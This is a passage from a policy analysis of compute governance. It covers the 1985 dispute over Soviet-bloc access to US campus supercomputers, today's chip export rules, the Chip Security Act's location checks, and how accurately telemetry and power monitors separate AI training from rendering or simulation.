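Forty years earlier, the US government tried to control scientists' access to supercomputers on American campuses. In early 1985 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, announced $200 million for supercomputer centres at four universities. Scientists across the country would apply for time on the machines, and all the work would be unclassified. NSF expected the government to adopt a policy on foreign users, so it put its own restriction in the contracts, barring citizens of China and of countries in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, from using the machines. The universities refused to sign, according to Physics Today's *Limits on NSF supercomputers stir furor on campuses*.

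The Defense Department wanted a much wider ban, and in late July it announced that it would try to keep Soviet-bloc students and scholars away from virtually all supercomputers in the country, as Sanger reported in *U.S. to Try to Bar Aliens From Supercomputers* (1985). Officials worried about their use in nuclear weapons design, aerodynamics and code-breaking. Stephen Bryen, a senior Pentagon official, argued that it made no sense to let foreigners use machines in America that the government would not export to their home countries.

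Another Pentagon official, Donald Goldstein, gave an example of research that might have both civilian and military uses. Soviet scientists had asked American colleagues for supercomputer time to model the atmospheric disaster that might follow a nuclear war. Goldstein saw an "obvious spillover" from this research to the study of how a nuclear explosion would affect an American target, and was not sure he wanted to help.

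The government also had a secret reason. Japan was the only other country that made supercomputers, and it had agreed with the United States to sell them abroad only if buyers kept out citizens of communist countries. The US Department of State's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), a set of since-declassified minutes and policy papers, records that Japan had already refused about three dozen visas on these grounds. American negotiators had told their partners that they planned to act at home too. Officials feared the agreement would collapse if American universities stayed open to the same people.

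The policy papers set out three options. The government could use visas to keep these scientists away from supercomputers, do the same but allow individual exceptions, or allow approved projects supervised by the people who ran the machines. Officials expected a complete ban to affect few people and to spare universities the work of enforcing it, but they acknowledged that it would stop harmless scientific projects. Supervision would let those projects continue, but managers would have to inspect programs and track users at distant terminals, and foreign buyers might demand the same freedom.

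Officials also thought monitoring might be enough to deter misuse, since visitors were unlikely to run military work if they expected someone to notice. But Soviet-bloc scientists had already received hundreds of hours on American supercomputers, and some officials believed that was enough time for significant military work.

The universities objected to the ban and to their role in enforcing it. Sanger (1985), in *Curb on Campus Computers*, quoted Robert Rosenzweig, the president of the Association of American Universities, who did not want faculty members to become "the policemen of advanced technology". An official at Cornell, one of the four sites, said it might have to withdraw from the project. Stanford had set a precedent in 1982, when it cancelled a visit by the Soviet robotics expert Nikolay Umnov rather than enforce the State Department's restrictions on what he could do there.

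They also doubted that the danger was real. Supercomputer time was scarce, and committees of scientists decided who received it. Michael Levine, a physicist at Carnegie-Mellon University, found it "laughable" that a university would give unknown people unrestricted access for unknown purposes. NSF checked the names of 700 principal investigators, the scientists in charge of its research grants, against State Department records and found that the ban might affect two of them (about 0.3%), both Czech. The check covered only these project leaders, but the government was also concerned about students and visiting scholars.

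Physics Today's *APS opposes proposed restrictions on NSF supercomputers* describes an alternative that NSF's director, Erich Bloch, offered in September. Centres would keep the machines in locked rooms, require passwords, and record each user's time to the millisecond. They would also give NSF lists of users, which intelligence agencies could see. Soviet-bloc students could have short, supervised sessions for coursework. Bloch argued that anyone who misused a research allocation would either be caught or fail to get more time. The proposal would have spared foreign scientists a ban but placed every user under more surveillance.

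The American Physical Society opposed the supercomputer restrictions in November 1985, calling them an "unprecedented intrusion" into academic freedom. It objected partly because of the precedent they might set. In a letter the following year, Robert Park of the society asked whether the government would also decide who could use campus equipment for growing thin crystal layers, or hundreds of other instruments that it would not allow to be exported (Park, 1986).

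The plan would also have left a large gap if it covered only universities, because private firms sold time on similar machines. The Hollywood company Digital Productions, for example, rented out its Cray X-MP when it was not using it for film and television graphics. State Department officials accepted that controls on campuses alone would not make sense, and wanted a policy that also covered private computers and, if possible, those of American allies.

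NSF initially gave in to the universities, replacing its ban with a promise that the centres would follow whatever national policy the government eventually adopted. San Diego and the centre near Princeton accepted this, though the Princeton centre reserved the right to withdraw. Illinois and Cornell objected even to the promise. Physics Today reported in September that NSF had dropped it for them, but in December it reported that every contract included it.

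In February 1986 the Los Angeles Times editorial *Big Brother Wins Another* said that the government had "apparently won" strict limits on Soviet-bloc scholars, and urged universities to refuse the limits. In May, physicists were still arguing against the policy. It remains uncertain how strictly the centres applied any limits and how many scientists they turned away. The limits lost their original purpose when the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991.

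Universities did gain a lasting protection for their results. On September 21, 1985, in the middle of the dispute, President Reagan signed a directive that fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should classify any results it needed to keep secret. It did not settle who could use a supercomputer. Current chip controls are milder than the Pentagon's plan on that question, because a Chinese student at Cornell can use the university's accelerators without a licence.

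### The shortage without any rule

Most academics have far fewer accelerators than any of these rules would allow them. The typical respondent to the 2024 survey described earlier could use about four GPUs at a time. Four H100s would have a combined TPP of about 63,000, roughly 0.5% of the November 2026 limit. They would cost about $125,000 at 2025 prices, more than many research grants allow for equipment. The survey had only 50 respondents, all in AI-related fields, so it is weak evidence about chemists or climate scientists. But AI researchers probably have more reason than most academics to buy GPUs.

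Governments try to fill the gap with shared machines. In January 2024 NSF started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers at American institutions time on government computers and on services donated by companies. Britain opened Isambard-AI in Bristol in 2025, with 5,448 of the same Nvidia chips that Alps uses. Germany hosts the European machine JUPITER, which has about 24,000 of them. Researchers usually have to compete for time on these machines, so the chip counts do not show how much one person can use.

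Switzerland's scheme better illustrates the difference public machines make. In late 2023 ETH Zurich and EPFL launched the Swiss AI Initiative with more than 10 million GPU hours on the Alps supercomputer. A researcher running four GPUs nonstop would need about 285 years to use that much. The initiative and the supercomputing centre used Alps to train Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter language model that they released in 2025 for anyone to download.

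Universities have to compete for chips with AI companies that can pay more and order earlier, so they may not benefit even if limits on exports to China leave more chips for buyers elsewhere. When academics pool their money for shared machines, the chips are bought in a few very large orders. A rule that exempts small purchases can therefore let a professor buy four GPUs but delay the shared machine that would have provided hundreds.

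## What must users reveal about themselves and their work?

US chip controls mostly require suppliers to find out who a customer is, where it has its headquarters and who owns it. Suppliers rarely have to find out what the customer is computing. In early December 2026 Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would add checks on where exported data-centre chips are. The table compares these measures with an earlier proposal for cloud providers.

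| Measure | Information | Who supplies it | Who sees it | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks by cloud providers (proposed in 2024) | Name, address, contact and payment details, internet addresses, owners | Foreign customers | The provider; the Commerce Department on request | Two years after the account closes or was last used |
| Remote-user lists (since January 2026) | Names of certain remote customers | Data-centre operators, through the exporter | The exporter, BIS and other agencies that review licences | Five years for the exporter's records |
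| Ownership checks (November 2026 rule) | Headquarters and ultimate parent | Customers of data centres abroad | The operator and its chip supplier; BIS if it reviews a licence or investigates | Five years for export records |
| Chip register (in the bill) | Location and current end user of each chip | Designers, sellers, exporters and others who handle the chips | The Commerce Department | No limit set |
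| On-site audits (in the bill) | Which chips are at the site | The chips' owner | The auditor and the Commerce Department | No limit set |
| Location pings (in the bill) | A chip's identity and response time | Software on the chip or server | The operator of the checking server; possibly BIS if a check fails | No limit set |

### Identity checks by cloud providers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers through know-your-customer checks, much as banks do. A provider would have collected each customer's name, address, email address, phone number, source of payment and the internet addresses they connected from. Corporate customers would also have had to name their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them. The provider would have verified the details, kept the records itself and described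 its procedures to the department every year.

The proposal applied to accounts of any size, including free trials. A Brazilian student who wanted to test one GPU for an afternoon would have had to prove who they were. Americans might have had to show that they were American, since a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without checking. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. They would not have had to report an animator or a chemist, but they would have needed some idea of what those customers were running.

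The reporting duty rested on Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked. The revocation did not end the identity checks, which rested on an earlier order that Trump signed in 2021, but the department does not appear to have issued a final rule on them. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced a milder measure, the Cloud Security Act. It would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the department, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

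A minimum rental size would have removed most of the 2024 proposal's burden on small users. If providers had checked only customers who rented more than 100 H100s at once, for example, freelance artists and academics with four GPUs would not have had to reveal anything. A large developer could try to avoid the checks by opening many small accounts, so providers would have to look for accounts that share payment details, which they already hold for billing.

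### Lists of remote users

The January 2026 rule that allows case-by-case review of some chip sales to China requires much more information. An exporter must give BIS a list of the buyer's intended remote users with ties to China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Belarus or Venezuela. Baker McKenzie explains that this includes any user that is in one of these places or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The application must also describe the physical security at the buyer's site. If the buyer rents out computing, the exporter must confirm that the weights of models trained on the chips (the numbers that make up each trained model) will not go to anyone outside the licence without BIS's permission.

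The duty to protect weights affects only AI users, but buyers must list all their expected remote users. A render service in Shanghai that wanted to buy H200s would have to name the film studios it expected to serve, even if none of them trained a model. Its customers change with every production, so the list could be out of date by the time the chips arrived.

BIS normally shares licence applications with the State, Defense and Energy departments. US law keeps them from the public unless the commerce secretary decides disclosure is in the national interest, and congressional committees can ask to see them. A render service may worry more about the exporter, which files the application and so sees the list. The exporter may be a chipmaker or distributor that also sells computing time. If the list includes a small drug company, a rival could infer that the company has started a large simulation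 project, even without details of the work.

The exporter does not need the names on the operator's list to ship a chip. BIS could let the operator send it the list directly, or an outside auditor could compare the names with US restricted lists and tell the exporter only whether it found a match. Either arrangement would keep the list from a commercial rival but not from the government.

BIS expected the new policy to add about 100 licence applications and 28.3 hours of paperwork a year, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* (2026). If the 28.3 hours cover all the applications, each would take about 17 minutes. That might be enough to fill in a form, but hardly enough to list remote users, describe a site's security and arrange laboratory tests. Storing the records takes less time. A related notice estimates that the five-year retention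 rule affects about 100,000 businesses and that storing each record takes them between a few seconds and a minute.

### Who owns the customer?

Under the November 2026 rule, an exporter may need a licence if a data centre abroad will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China and other listed countries. Suppliers therefore have to find out where a data centre's customers have their headquarters and who ultimately owns them. In June 2026, Crowell & Moring advised chip exporters to trace the ultimate owners of all their customers, wherever they operate.

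A customer might show its company registration and a list of its shareholders. If a shareholder is another company, the supplier has to check who owns that company too, and so on up to the ultimate owners. This is easy for a public university but can be awkward for a film production. Producers often set up a new company for each film, with co-producers from several countries as shareholders, so a customer requesting a thousand GPUs may be only a few weeks old.

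The rule depends on where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. A Berlin start-up should not become a Chinese customer through a Chinese fund's 5% stake or the nationality of the start-up's employees. But if a Chinese publisher bought a Paris games studio that was renting GPUs in Norway, the studio's use would start to count towards the limit. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule covers changes of ownership after the original export, so an operator close to the limit would need to repeat its checks.

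None of this reveals what a studio or laboratory is working on. Only a retailer that relies on the exemption for recommender systems would have to show what its chips are doing.

Operators could also report less. The limit applies to a total, so an operator could tell BIS the combined computing power it provides to customers from the listed countries without naming them. If Chinese-owned studios rented 400 H100s from it, the operator would report about 6.3 million TPP. Executive Order 14110 similarly asked cluster owners for a location and total computing power. However, a careless or dishonest operator could misclassify customers, so BIS would sometimes have to inspect their names.

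### The Chip Security Act

On December 8, 2026, congressional negotiators released the text of the annual US defence bill, which included the Chip Security Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). A House committee was due to take up the bill the next day, before final votes in both chambers. The new export controls were not yet law on December 9, but Bloomberg expected Congress to pass them within days.

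The defence bill contains two other export measures. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment. Both would mainly restrict sales, while the Chip Security Act would collect information about chips after they leave the United States.

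The bill's requirements have become more flexible. The version submitted to the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) in August 2025 required every covered chip to have a mechanism "that permits location verification" before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill in March 2026. In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed letting the Commerce Department choose among on-site audits, written confirmations from trusted owners, location pings and other methods. The details below come from this amendment, and the December text may differ.

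The department would have to issue a final rule within a year after the law passes, so the checks might not begin until the end of 2027. The requirement would apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A university in Thailand that sold its old servers to another Thai university might have to arrange a check before the sale. Chips inside the United States would be exempt.

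#### Registers and inspections

Huizenga's amendment would also allow, but not require, the commerce secretary to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end user. To maintain it, the secretary could demand information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips. The amendment sets no date for deleting old entries. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by Rehman (2026), argues that the record should be compulsory because it could help inspectors verify a future treaty on AI. Using the record this way would also make it more intrusive, because information that companies had supplied to stop smuggling would serve a second purpose.

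A register listing only each chip's serial number, city and responsible owner could be enough for investigators to trace a smuggled chip. If it also listed every cloud customer as an "end user", it would show who was renting what and would need constant updates. The amendment does not define "end user", so whether cloud customers must be listed would depend largely on the department's rule.

BIS officers already visit buyers abroad to check that goods are where they should be. In October 2024 BIS created a scheme that lets data centres seek advance approval so they can receive chips faster. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), applicants may have to give detailed information about their customers and security, and the host country must also provide assurances.

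A harmless buyer can face restrictions because its own government blocks a check. Under a policy from October 2022, BIS can put an organisation on its Unverified List if the host government prevents a check for 60 days, and can move it to the stricter Entity List after another 60 days. A Chinese university, for example, cannot admit American officials without its government's cooperation.

Rehman also criticised the bill's "periodic" audits, because an owner who knows the date can hide or move equipment before the auditor arrives. Surprise visits would catch more smuggling but disrupt honest users more. A hospital or film studio would have to find an escort for the auditor at short notice and keep confidential material out of sight.

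Huizenga's amendment would let a company headquartered in the United States, or its subsidiary, avoid visits by confirming in writing that it still has all its chips, if it keeps secure control of them throughout their lives. Other owners could do the same only if the secretary judged them reliable. An American cloud company in São Paulo might therefore sign a statement, while a nearby university had to admit auditors or install location software.

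#### Consumer cards

Huizenga's amendment excludes chips "not designed or marketed for use in a data center", whatever their total processing performance (TPP). An exporter needs a licence or an exception to send an RTX 5090 to China, but the card would not need to report its location. Gamers and artists who work at home would therefore have nothing to reveal under the act. The amendment also excludes CPUs, which many render farms and university clusters use.

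The rules are less clear for server cards that companies buy for graphics, such as Nvidia's L4 and L40. These cards are designed for data centres, so they fall within the amendment's main definition. But under another clause, nothing in the act directs the secretary to require checks on chips that are not for "artificial intelligence datacenter use". Nvidia also sells both cards for AI, so a render service abroad probably could not rely on that clause.

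### How a chip can show where it is

A location ping is based on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. The chip cannot prepare the reply in advance because it does not know the number. The signal has to go there and back, so the server divides the time by two:

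maximum distance = speed of light × response time ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore checks a chip that should be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, and the reply arrives after 6 milliseconds. Light travels about 300,000 km a second:

300,000 km/s × 0.006 s ÷ 2 = 900 km

The chip must be within 900 km of Singapore. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km away, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 13 milliseconds. In practice the chip is probably within 600 km, because light travels about a third slower in optical fibre. Servers in other cities could narrow the area further.

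A slow connection makes a chip look farther away than it is. If congestion delayed the reply to 20 milliseconds, the maximum possible distance would grow to 3,000 km. Hainan is within that range, so the check could no longer rule out China, even though the chip had not moved. Huizenga's amendment gives owners reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism before they might have to report a failed check to BIS.

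The method is also less useful near the Chinese border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there would need a reply in less than a millisecond to rule out the possibility that the chip is in China. The chip might take longer than that to sign the number. Data centres in northern Vietnam might therefore need audits instead, while a chip in Brazil could pass even with a poor connection.

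A ping does not show what the chip is computing. The reply contains the chip's identity and a signature, and the server adds the time and the network address. None of these depends on the program or the data in the chip's memory, so the chip gives the same kind of reply whether it is rendering a film or training a chatbot. But repeated pings show how many chips are at a site and when they move, which may reveal a company's plans. The software could also send other readings, such as power draw, which might show what kind of work the chip is doing. A rule could prevent this by specifying exactly what the reply may contain.

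Supporters and opponents disagree about whether pings are practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members would have to implement the bill, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia had privately told him tracking was feasible. Nvidia, a member of the association, never put this in writing. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) also argues that the technology exists, but GeoComply sells location checks and could profit from the law.

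Owners also fear that a chip that can report its location could be made to switch itself off. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, part of the non-profit's campaign for the bill, says the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches and backdoors. Huizenga's wording is weaker, stating only that nothing in the act may be read as directing the secretary to require a kill switch or a mechanism that stops a chip working outside a permitted area. The act leaves the secretary's other export-control powers intact, so it would not clearly prevent a future rule from requiring either.

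### Confidential work

A licence application or an inspection can reveal a user's confidential work even when nobody is trying to learn about it. An application must state how the buyer will use the goods, so a laboratory in Singapore that needs a licence for a server may have to describe an unpublished project. "Simulation of proteins" would reveal little, but an official who doubted the answer could ask for more detail. The laboratory has no obvious way to limit how many officials read its reply.

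Film studios often require firms that handle unreleased footage, such as render services, to keep visitors out of work areas and isolate production networks from the internet. An auditor's visit could breach the first condition, and answering a ping over the internet could breach the second. A render service could take the auditor to the server room while the screens were off, or route pings through a separate machine that could not read the footage. It would still need its client's consent, and a small service might have to renegotiate several contracts.

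An auditor can count a hospital's AI chips without opening patients' files, but a computer's job log may contain a patient's name or the title of a study. If inspectors asked for the logs, the hospital would have to remove such details or break its duty of confidentiality. An independent auditor could instead read the logs at the hospital and report only the number of chips and whether they were all present.

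Huizenga's amendment requires the department to clarify how its rules would work in countries with strict data laws, and to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when it designs later, stronger checks. BIS would not necessarily need reports on successful checks, because the amendment mentions a reporting duty only for failed ones. A third party could run the servers and keep the rest of the data. But the secretary could still demand locations and end users for the register, and a court could order the third party to hand over its files.

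### Delay, refusal and fixed costs

A check that takes a week matters little to a university planning a new cluster but may be too slow for a studio that has to finish a film this month. Licences take longer. US regulations give the agencies 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the president, not counting time spent waiting for answers from the applicant. A provider could reduce the delay by checking regular customers in advance and repeating the check only when their ownership changed.

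Some providers will find it easier to refuse a customer than to investigate one. Renting out 20 H100s for a week would bring in about $19,000 at $5.60 an hour each, the price Sastry and colleagues used in 2024. If a lawyer charging $500 an hour took four hours to trace the customer's owners, the fee would be more than a tenth of that. A mistake could cost far more, since the civil penalty for an export violation can be twice the value of the transaction, and a wilful violation can lead to prison.

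Little public evidence shows how often providers refuse customers for these reasons. Most of the objections quoted here come from companies or trade groups that would have to pay for the checks, so they have a reason to emphasise the cost. The warning to BIS after the 2022 rule that smaller firms might "over-comply" was only a prediction. Customers who get no reply from a cloud company rarely learn whether export rules were the reason.

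The smallest providers may be able to avoid most ownership checks under the November 2026 rule. A company with 700 H100s would stay below the limit even if all its customers were Chinese, provided its data centres were not linked to anyone else's. It would still have to screen for sanctioned customers but would not need to trace every shareholder.

Compliance costs take up the largest share of revenue for providers just above the limit. Suppose compliance staff and software cost $200,000 a year. A provider with 1,000 H100s, rented out half the time at $2 an hour, would earn about $8.8 million and spend 2.3% of it on compliance. A provider with 100,000 H100s and the same compliance costs would spend 0.02%. The large provider's costs would be higher in reality, but probably not a hundred times higher.

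Small providers could share the expense of identity checks by using the same company to do them. A studio would have to prove who owns it only once and could then rent from any of these providers, which would also shorten the wait for access before a deadline. However, the checking company would hold ownership documents for thousands of customers, and one break-in could expose them all.

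## Can a monitor tell AI training from rendering or simulation?

Detectors that researchers built in 2026 separated AI training from other work with 97% to 98% accuracy in laboratory tests, using readings such as power draw, memory use and temperature. But the tests included few rendering or simulation programs, and on a machine where training is rare, a 3% error rate is enough to make most alarms false.

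US chip rules do not require monitoring that distinguishes AI training from other computing. The main proposals for it concern future agreements to limit large training runs, such as the treaty that would put every cluster of more than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. Identity checks and inspections can show who has the chips and where they are, but they reveal little about what the chips are doing. A reliable monitor could help studios and laboratories, because a rule could then exempt machines that never train AI models.

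### How training shows up in power and memory

Training a neural network repeats three stages. In the forward pass, the chip runs a batch of data through the network and compares the output with the right answer. In the backward pass, it calculates how much each of the network's parameters contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. In the optimizer update, it adjusts the parameters. Running a model, called inference, needs only the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much arithmetic and energy as running the model on it.

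These stages use the chip differently. The forward and backward passes keep the arithmetic units busy and draw a lot of power. The update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so power dips briefly. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found that the update did more than any other stage to distinguish training from other workloads.

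Training on a large cluster adds another rhythm to its power use, because the chips must stop to exchange results at every step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated this as a cycle of about one second, with power falling by roughly 30% during the exchange. When thousands of chips do this together, a meter on the building's power supply may be able to detect the pattern.

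Like AI training, rendering and simulation are repetitive, but usually at different speeds. A film renderer loads a scene and then calculates steadily until the frame is finished, which can take minutes or hours. A protein simulation may take hundreds of steps a second. But a preview render that finishes one simple frame a second could have a rhythm close to that of training, as could a weather model whose chips exchange data about once a second.

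### Tests on ordinary work

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, ran the largest test with real GPUs. They used Nvidia's standard software to collect telemetry, or readings of a chip's physical state, once a second. The nine readings were power draw, temperature, the amount of memory in use, how busy the processor and the memory were, two clock speeds, and the data traffic into and out of the GPU. None of these shows the program or its data.

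They made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200. Of these, 867 were AI training, 352 were inference and 185 were neither. The last group consisted of 65 runs of scientific calculation, 36 of rendering or video processing, 36 of cryptocurrency mining, 34 with an idle GPU and 14 of other kinds.

The detector was a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many simple decision trees. It learned from some of the runs and classified the others with 98.2% accuracy. It identified 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of non-training runs. The detector needed data on how the readings changed over time, because a snapshot of how hard a chip is working can mislead. In a separate check, 101 of 286 non-training set-ups (35%) did an amount of arithmetic per byte of memory traffic that was within the normal range for training.

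The 3.06% figure counts 30-second stretches of telemetry and pools all the work that was not training, so it is not an error rate for rendering or science. About two thirds of those runs were AI inference, and only 36 of the 537 (6.7%) were rendering or video. If every run supplied the same number of stretches, the same figure could come from a detector that misread none of the rendering and video data, or from one that misread almost half of it and nothing else. Both extremes are unlikely, but Rahman and Tajdari give no separate error rate for rendering or for science, so the true rates could differ a lot from 3%.

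Another of their tests is closer to what a scientist with home-made software would face. They left one undisguised workload at a time out of the detector's training data, then tested the detector on it. Average accuracy was an encouraging 97.6%, but this is again an average over training, inference and all other workloads.

Gargiulo and Kulp measured power from outside the chip by clamping a current probe around the power cables of one H200. They took about 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. Their 930 ordinary recordings covered 17 language models, each during inference and three types of training, and 25 non-AI workloads. The detector sorted recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not been trained on. Labelling every recording "training" would have been 55% accurate.

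The 25 non-AI workloads were an idle GPU and 24 small tasks, such as sorting numbers, copying memory and multiplying matrices. Some of these tasks are building blocks of scientific programs, but a full simulation combines many of them and also waits for disks and other chips. None of the 25 was a renderer. The experiment therefore shows that training looks different from simple GPU tasks, but it does not show that training looks different from rendering or a full simulation.

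Deliberate disguise lowers the accuracy of such detectors, so researchers also train them on disguised examples. This can make the detectors flag more legitimate work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's detector from their recordings and tested it on new ones. The basic version flagged 2.4% of the time that a language model spent reading prompts, which is ordinary inference. The version also trained on disguised examples flagged all of it.

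### An honest but undeclared render

Kimpson's own monitor learns only the electrical pattern of the work that the operator declares a GPU will do, so it needs no examples of training. In the experiment, the declared activities for an H200 were processing prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. The monitor compared the current with its reference recordings in five-second stretches and raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive stretches did not match. It flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained training. On declared work it raised one alarm in 8.8 hours, but the GPU was idle for nearly all of that time.

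A legitimate but undeclared render job would almost certainly set off the monitor. Kimpson did not test a renderer, but did run 57 minutes of undeclared non-AI work, including matrix multiplication and memory-heavy tasks. The monitor was in alarm for 99.8% of that time. It also gave this work about the same scores as hidden training, so an inspector could not use the score to tell rendering from AI training. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to questions but does not by itself show a violation.

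A render service could declare rendering in advance, but someone would first have to record it while an inspector watched. The reference would also have to be broad. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the reference, the monitor flagged all of it, even though the reference included the same language model's other work. With a reference made from a few minutes of one session, the monitor flagged 29% of the same activity on other days. Nobody has tested whether one set of recordings could cover a studio's work, where one shot may be full of hair and the next full of smoke. The method seems better suited to a data centre that serves a few AI models all day than to a university where users write new programs every week.

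### Why most alarms can be wrong

Suppose a science cluster runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are AI training. If a monitor makes one decision about each job and has the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari reported, the expected results are:

True alarms: 100 × 0.989 ≈ 99

False alarms: 9,900 × 0.0306 ≈ 303

Share of alarms that are correct: 99 ÷ (99 + 303) ≈ 25%

Three in four alarms are false, even though the monitor is right about almost 97% of the jobs that aren't training. There are so many of these jobs that the small percentage it gets wrong outnumbers all the training jobs. The share of false alarms depends on the kind of machine, and applying the same two error rates to other mixes of 10,000 jobs gives different shares.

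| Machine | Training jobs | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Render farm with no AI training | 0 | 0 | 306 | 0% |
| Science cluster with a little | 100 | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| Mixed university cluster | 1,000 | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| AI laboratory | 5,000 | 4,945 | 153 | 97% |

In Rahman and Tajdari's test, about 97% of the flagged stretches were actually training. That figure depended on their mix of runs, 62% of which were training, and would not apply to a weather centre.

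### Repeated readings and stricter alarms

A one-hour job contains 120 separate 30-second stretches, so a monitor can make many decisions about it. If a single flag were enough to raise an alarm, and each decision had an independent 3.06% chance of being wrong, about 98% of honest one-hour jobs would raise a false alarm.

Requiring two readings to agree has the opposite effect. If the monitor read each job twice and raised an alarm only when both readings looked like training, it would falsely flag about 9 of the 9,900 other jobs, assuming the errors were independent. It would still catch about 98 of the 100 training jobs, so 91% of the alarms would be correct.

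But the errors may not be independent. A fluid simulation that resembles training at one check will probably still resemble it at the next. If half of the 303 false alarms came from programs like that, about 150 would remain however often the monitor checked.

Kimpson and colleagues used simulated data-centre power readings to test a more careful way of combining evidence. Their detector examined five-minute periods, with a 1% chance of a false alarm in each. A day has 288 such periods, so a rule that acted on any single flag would raise a false alarm every day for most data centres without a large training run. They instead added up the evidence from one period to the next and raised an alarm only when the total became very unlikely for such a centre. The method produced 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. They warn that errors at a real site could be more closely related, for example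 because the same background work runs for weeks.

They also found that three detectors that separated training from inference perfectly in simulation each misclassified five other loads as training at least 97% of the time. These loads included a non-AI program with a training-like cycle, a regular stream of requests to an AI model, and the oscillation of a power controller. The researchers designed the non-AI program to resemble training, so the result does not show how common such programs are. But if a simulation and a training run produce the same power trace, a detector that uses only the trace cannot tell them apart, and more readings will only increase its confidence in the wrong answer.

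The other remedy is a higher alarm threshold. Rahman and Tajdari's detector gives a probability that a GPU is training, and its operator can choose how high that probability must be to trigger an alarm. If a higher threshold cut false alarms to 0.1% and detection to 90% (invented figures), the example of 10,000 jobs would produce 90 true alarms and about 10 false ones. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to prefer a low threshold and a cloud company to prefer a high one, to avoid flagging its own customers. An artist or a chemist would be better off with the higher threshold.

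### Training that no rule forbids

Even a correct alarm shows only that a chip is training something. Under the proposed treaty, a student who trains a small language model would need no approval, but would set off the same alarm as a company that breaks the ban on very large training runs. The monitor would flag about 5,100 of the 10,000 jobs on the AI laboratory's machine in the table. If all the laboratory's training were permitted, none of those alarms would point to a violation.

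Some graphics work is also training. In Gaussian splatting, a program represents a scene as millions of small, soft-edged blobs. It repeatedly draws the scene, measures how far the result is from a set of images, works backwards to find the cause of the error and adjusts the blobs, much as an AI developer trains a network. According to Radiance Fields' *Inside Rodeo FX's Use of Gaussian Splatting for HBO's Dune*, effects artists rendered 900 images of a palace for a television series, then used them to train a model of about 18 million blobs, small enough to run on an RTX 4090. They had a usable result within thirty minutes.

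Half an hour at an RTX 4090's peak 32-bit speed is about 1.5 × 10^17 operations, less than 1/60,000 of the amount that would need approval under the treaty. The detector might still be right to call such a run training. A list of approved graphics software would not settle whether a run is training, because *VkSplat* (Chen, Ibrahim and Liu, 2026) does this kind of training entirely through Vulkan, a standard interface for graphics programs.

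A monitor for such a rule would therefore have to estimate how much computation a job used as well as what kind it was. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, derives an upper limit on hidden computation from a record of power draw. In their other paper, they describe this limit as weak against an operator who wants to cheat. Kimpson adds that the limit becomes much tighter if inspectors can rerun the declared work, but a studio would then have to hand over unreleased scenes.

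Small users may not need a monitor. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that large training runs are hard to distinguish from other AI work at the chip level, because both consist of basic arithmetic. It suggests that an operator could instead show that its unexplained chip time is too short for a violation. The farm with 48 RTX 4090s described earlier would need years to complete a banned run, so it could keep all its jobs private for a year and still show that it had not completed one. It could not rule out a run that needed approval, because that would take only a few weeks.

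### From the laboratory to a shared cluster

*Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) covers 75,703 jobs that ran in a single month on the GPUs of Perlmutter, a supercomputer at Berkeley Lab. A monitor with Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 2,300 of those jobs, or 75 a day, if few of them were training. Someone would have to look into each one, and a scientist might have to explain unpublished work.

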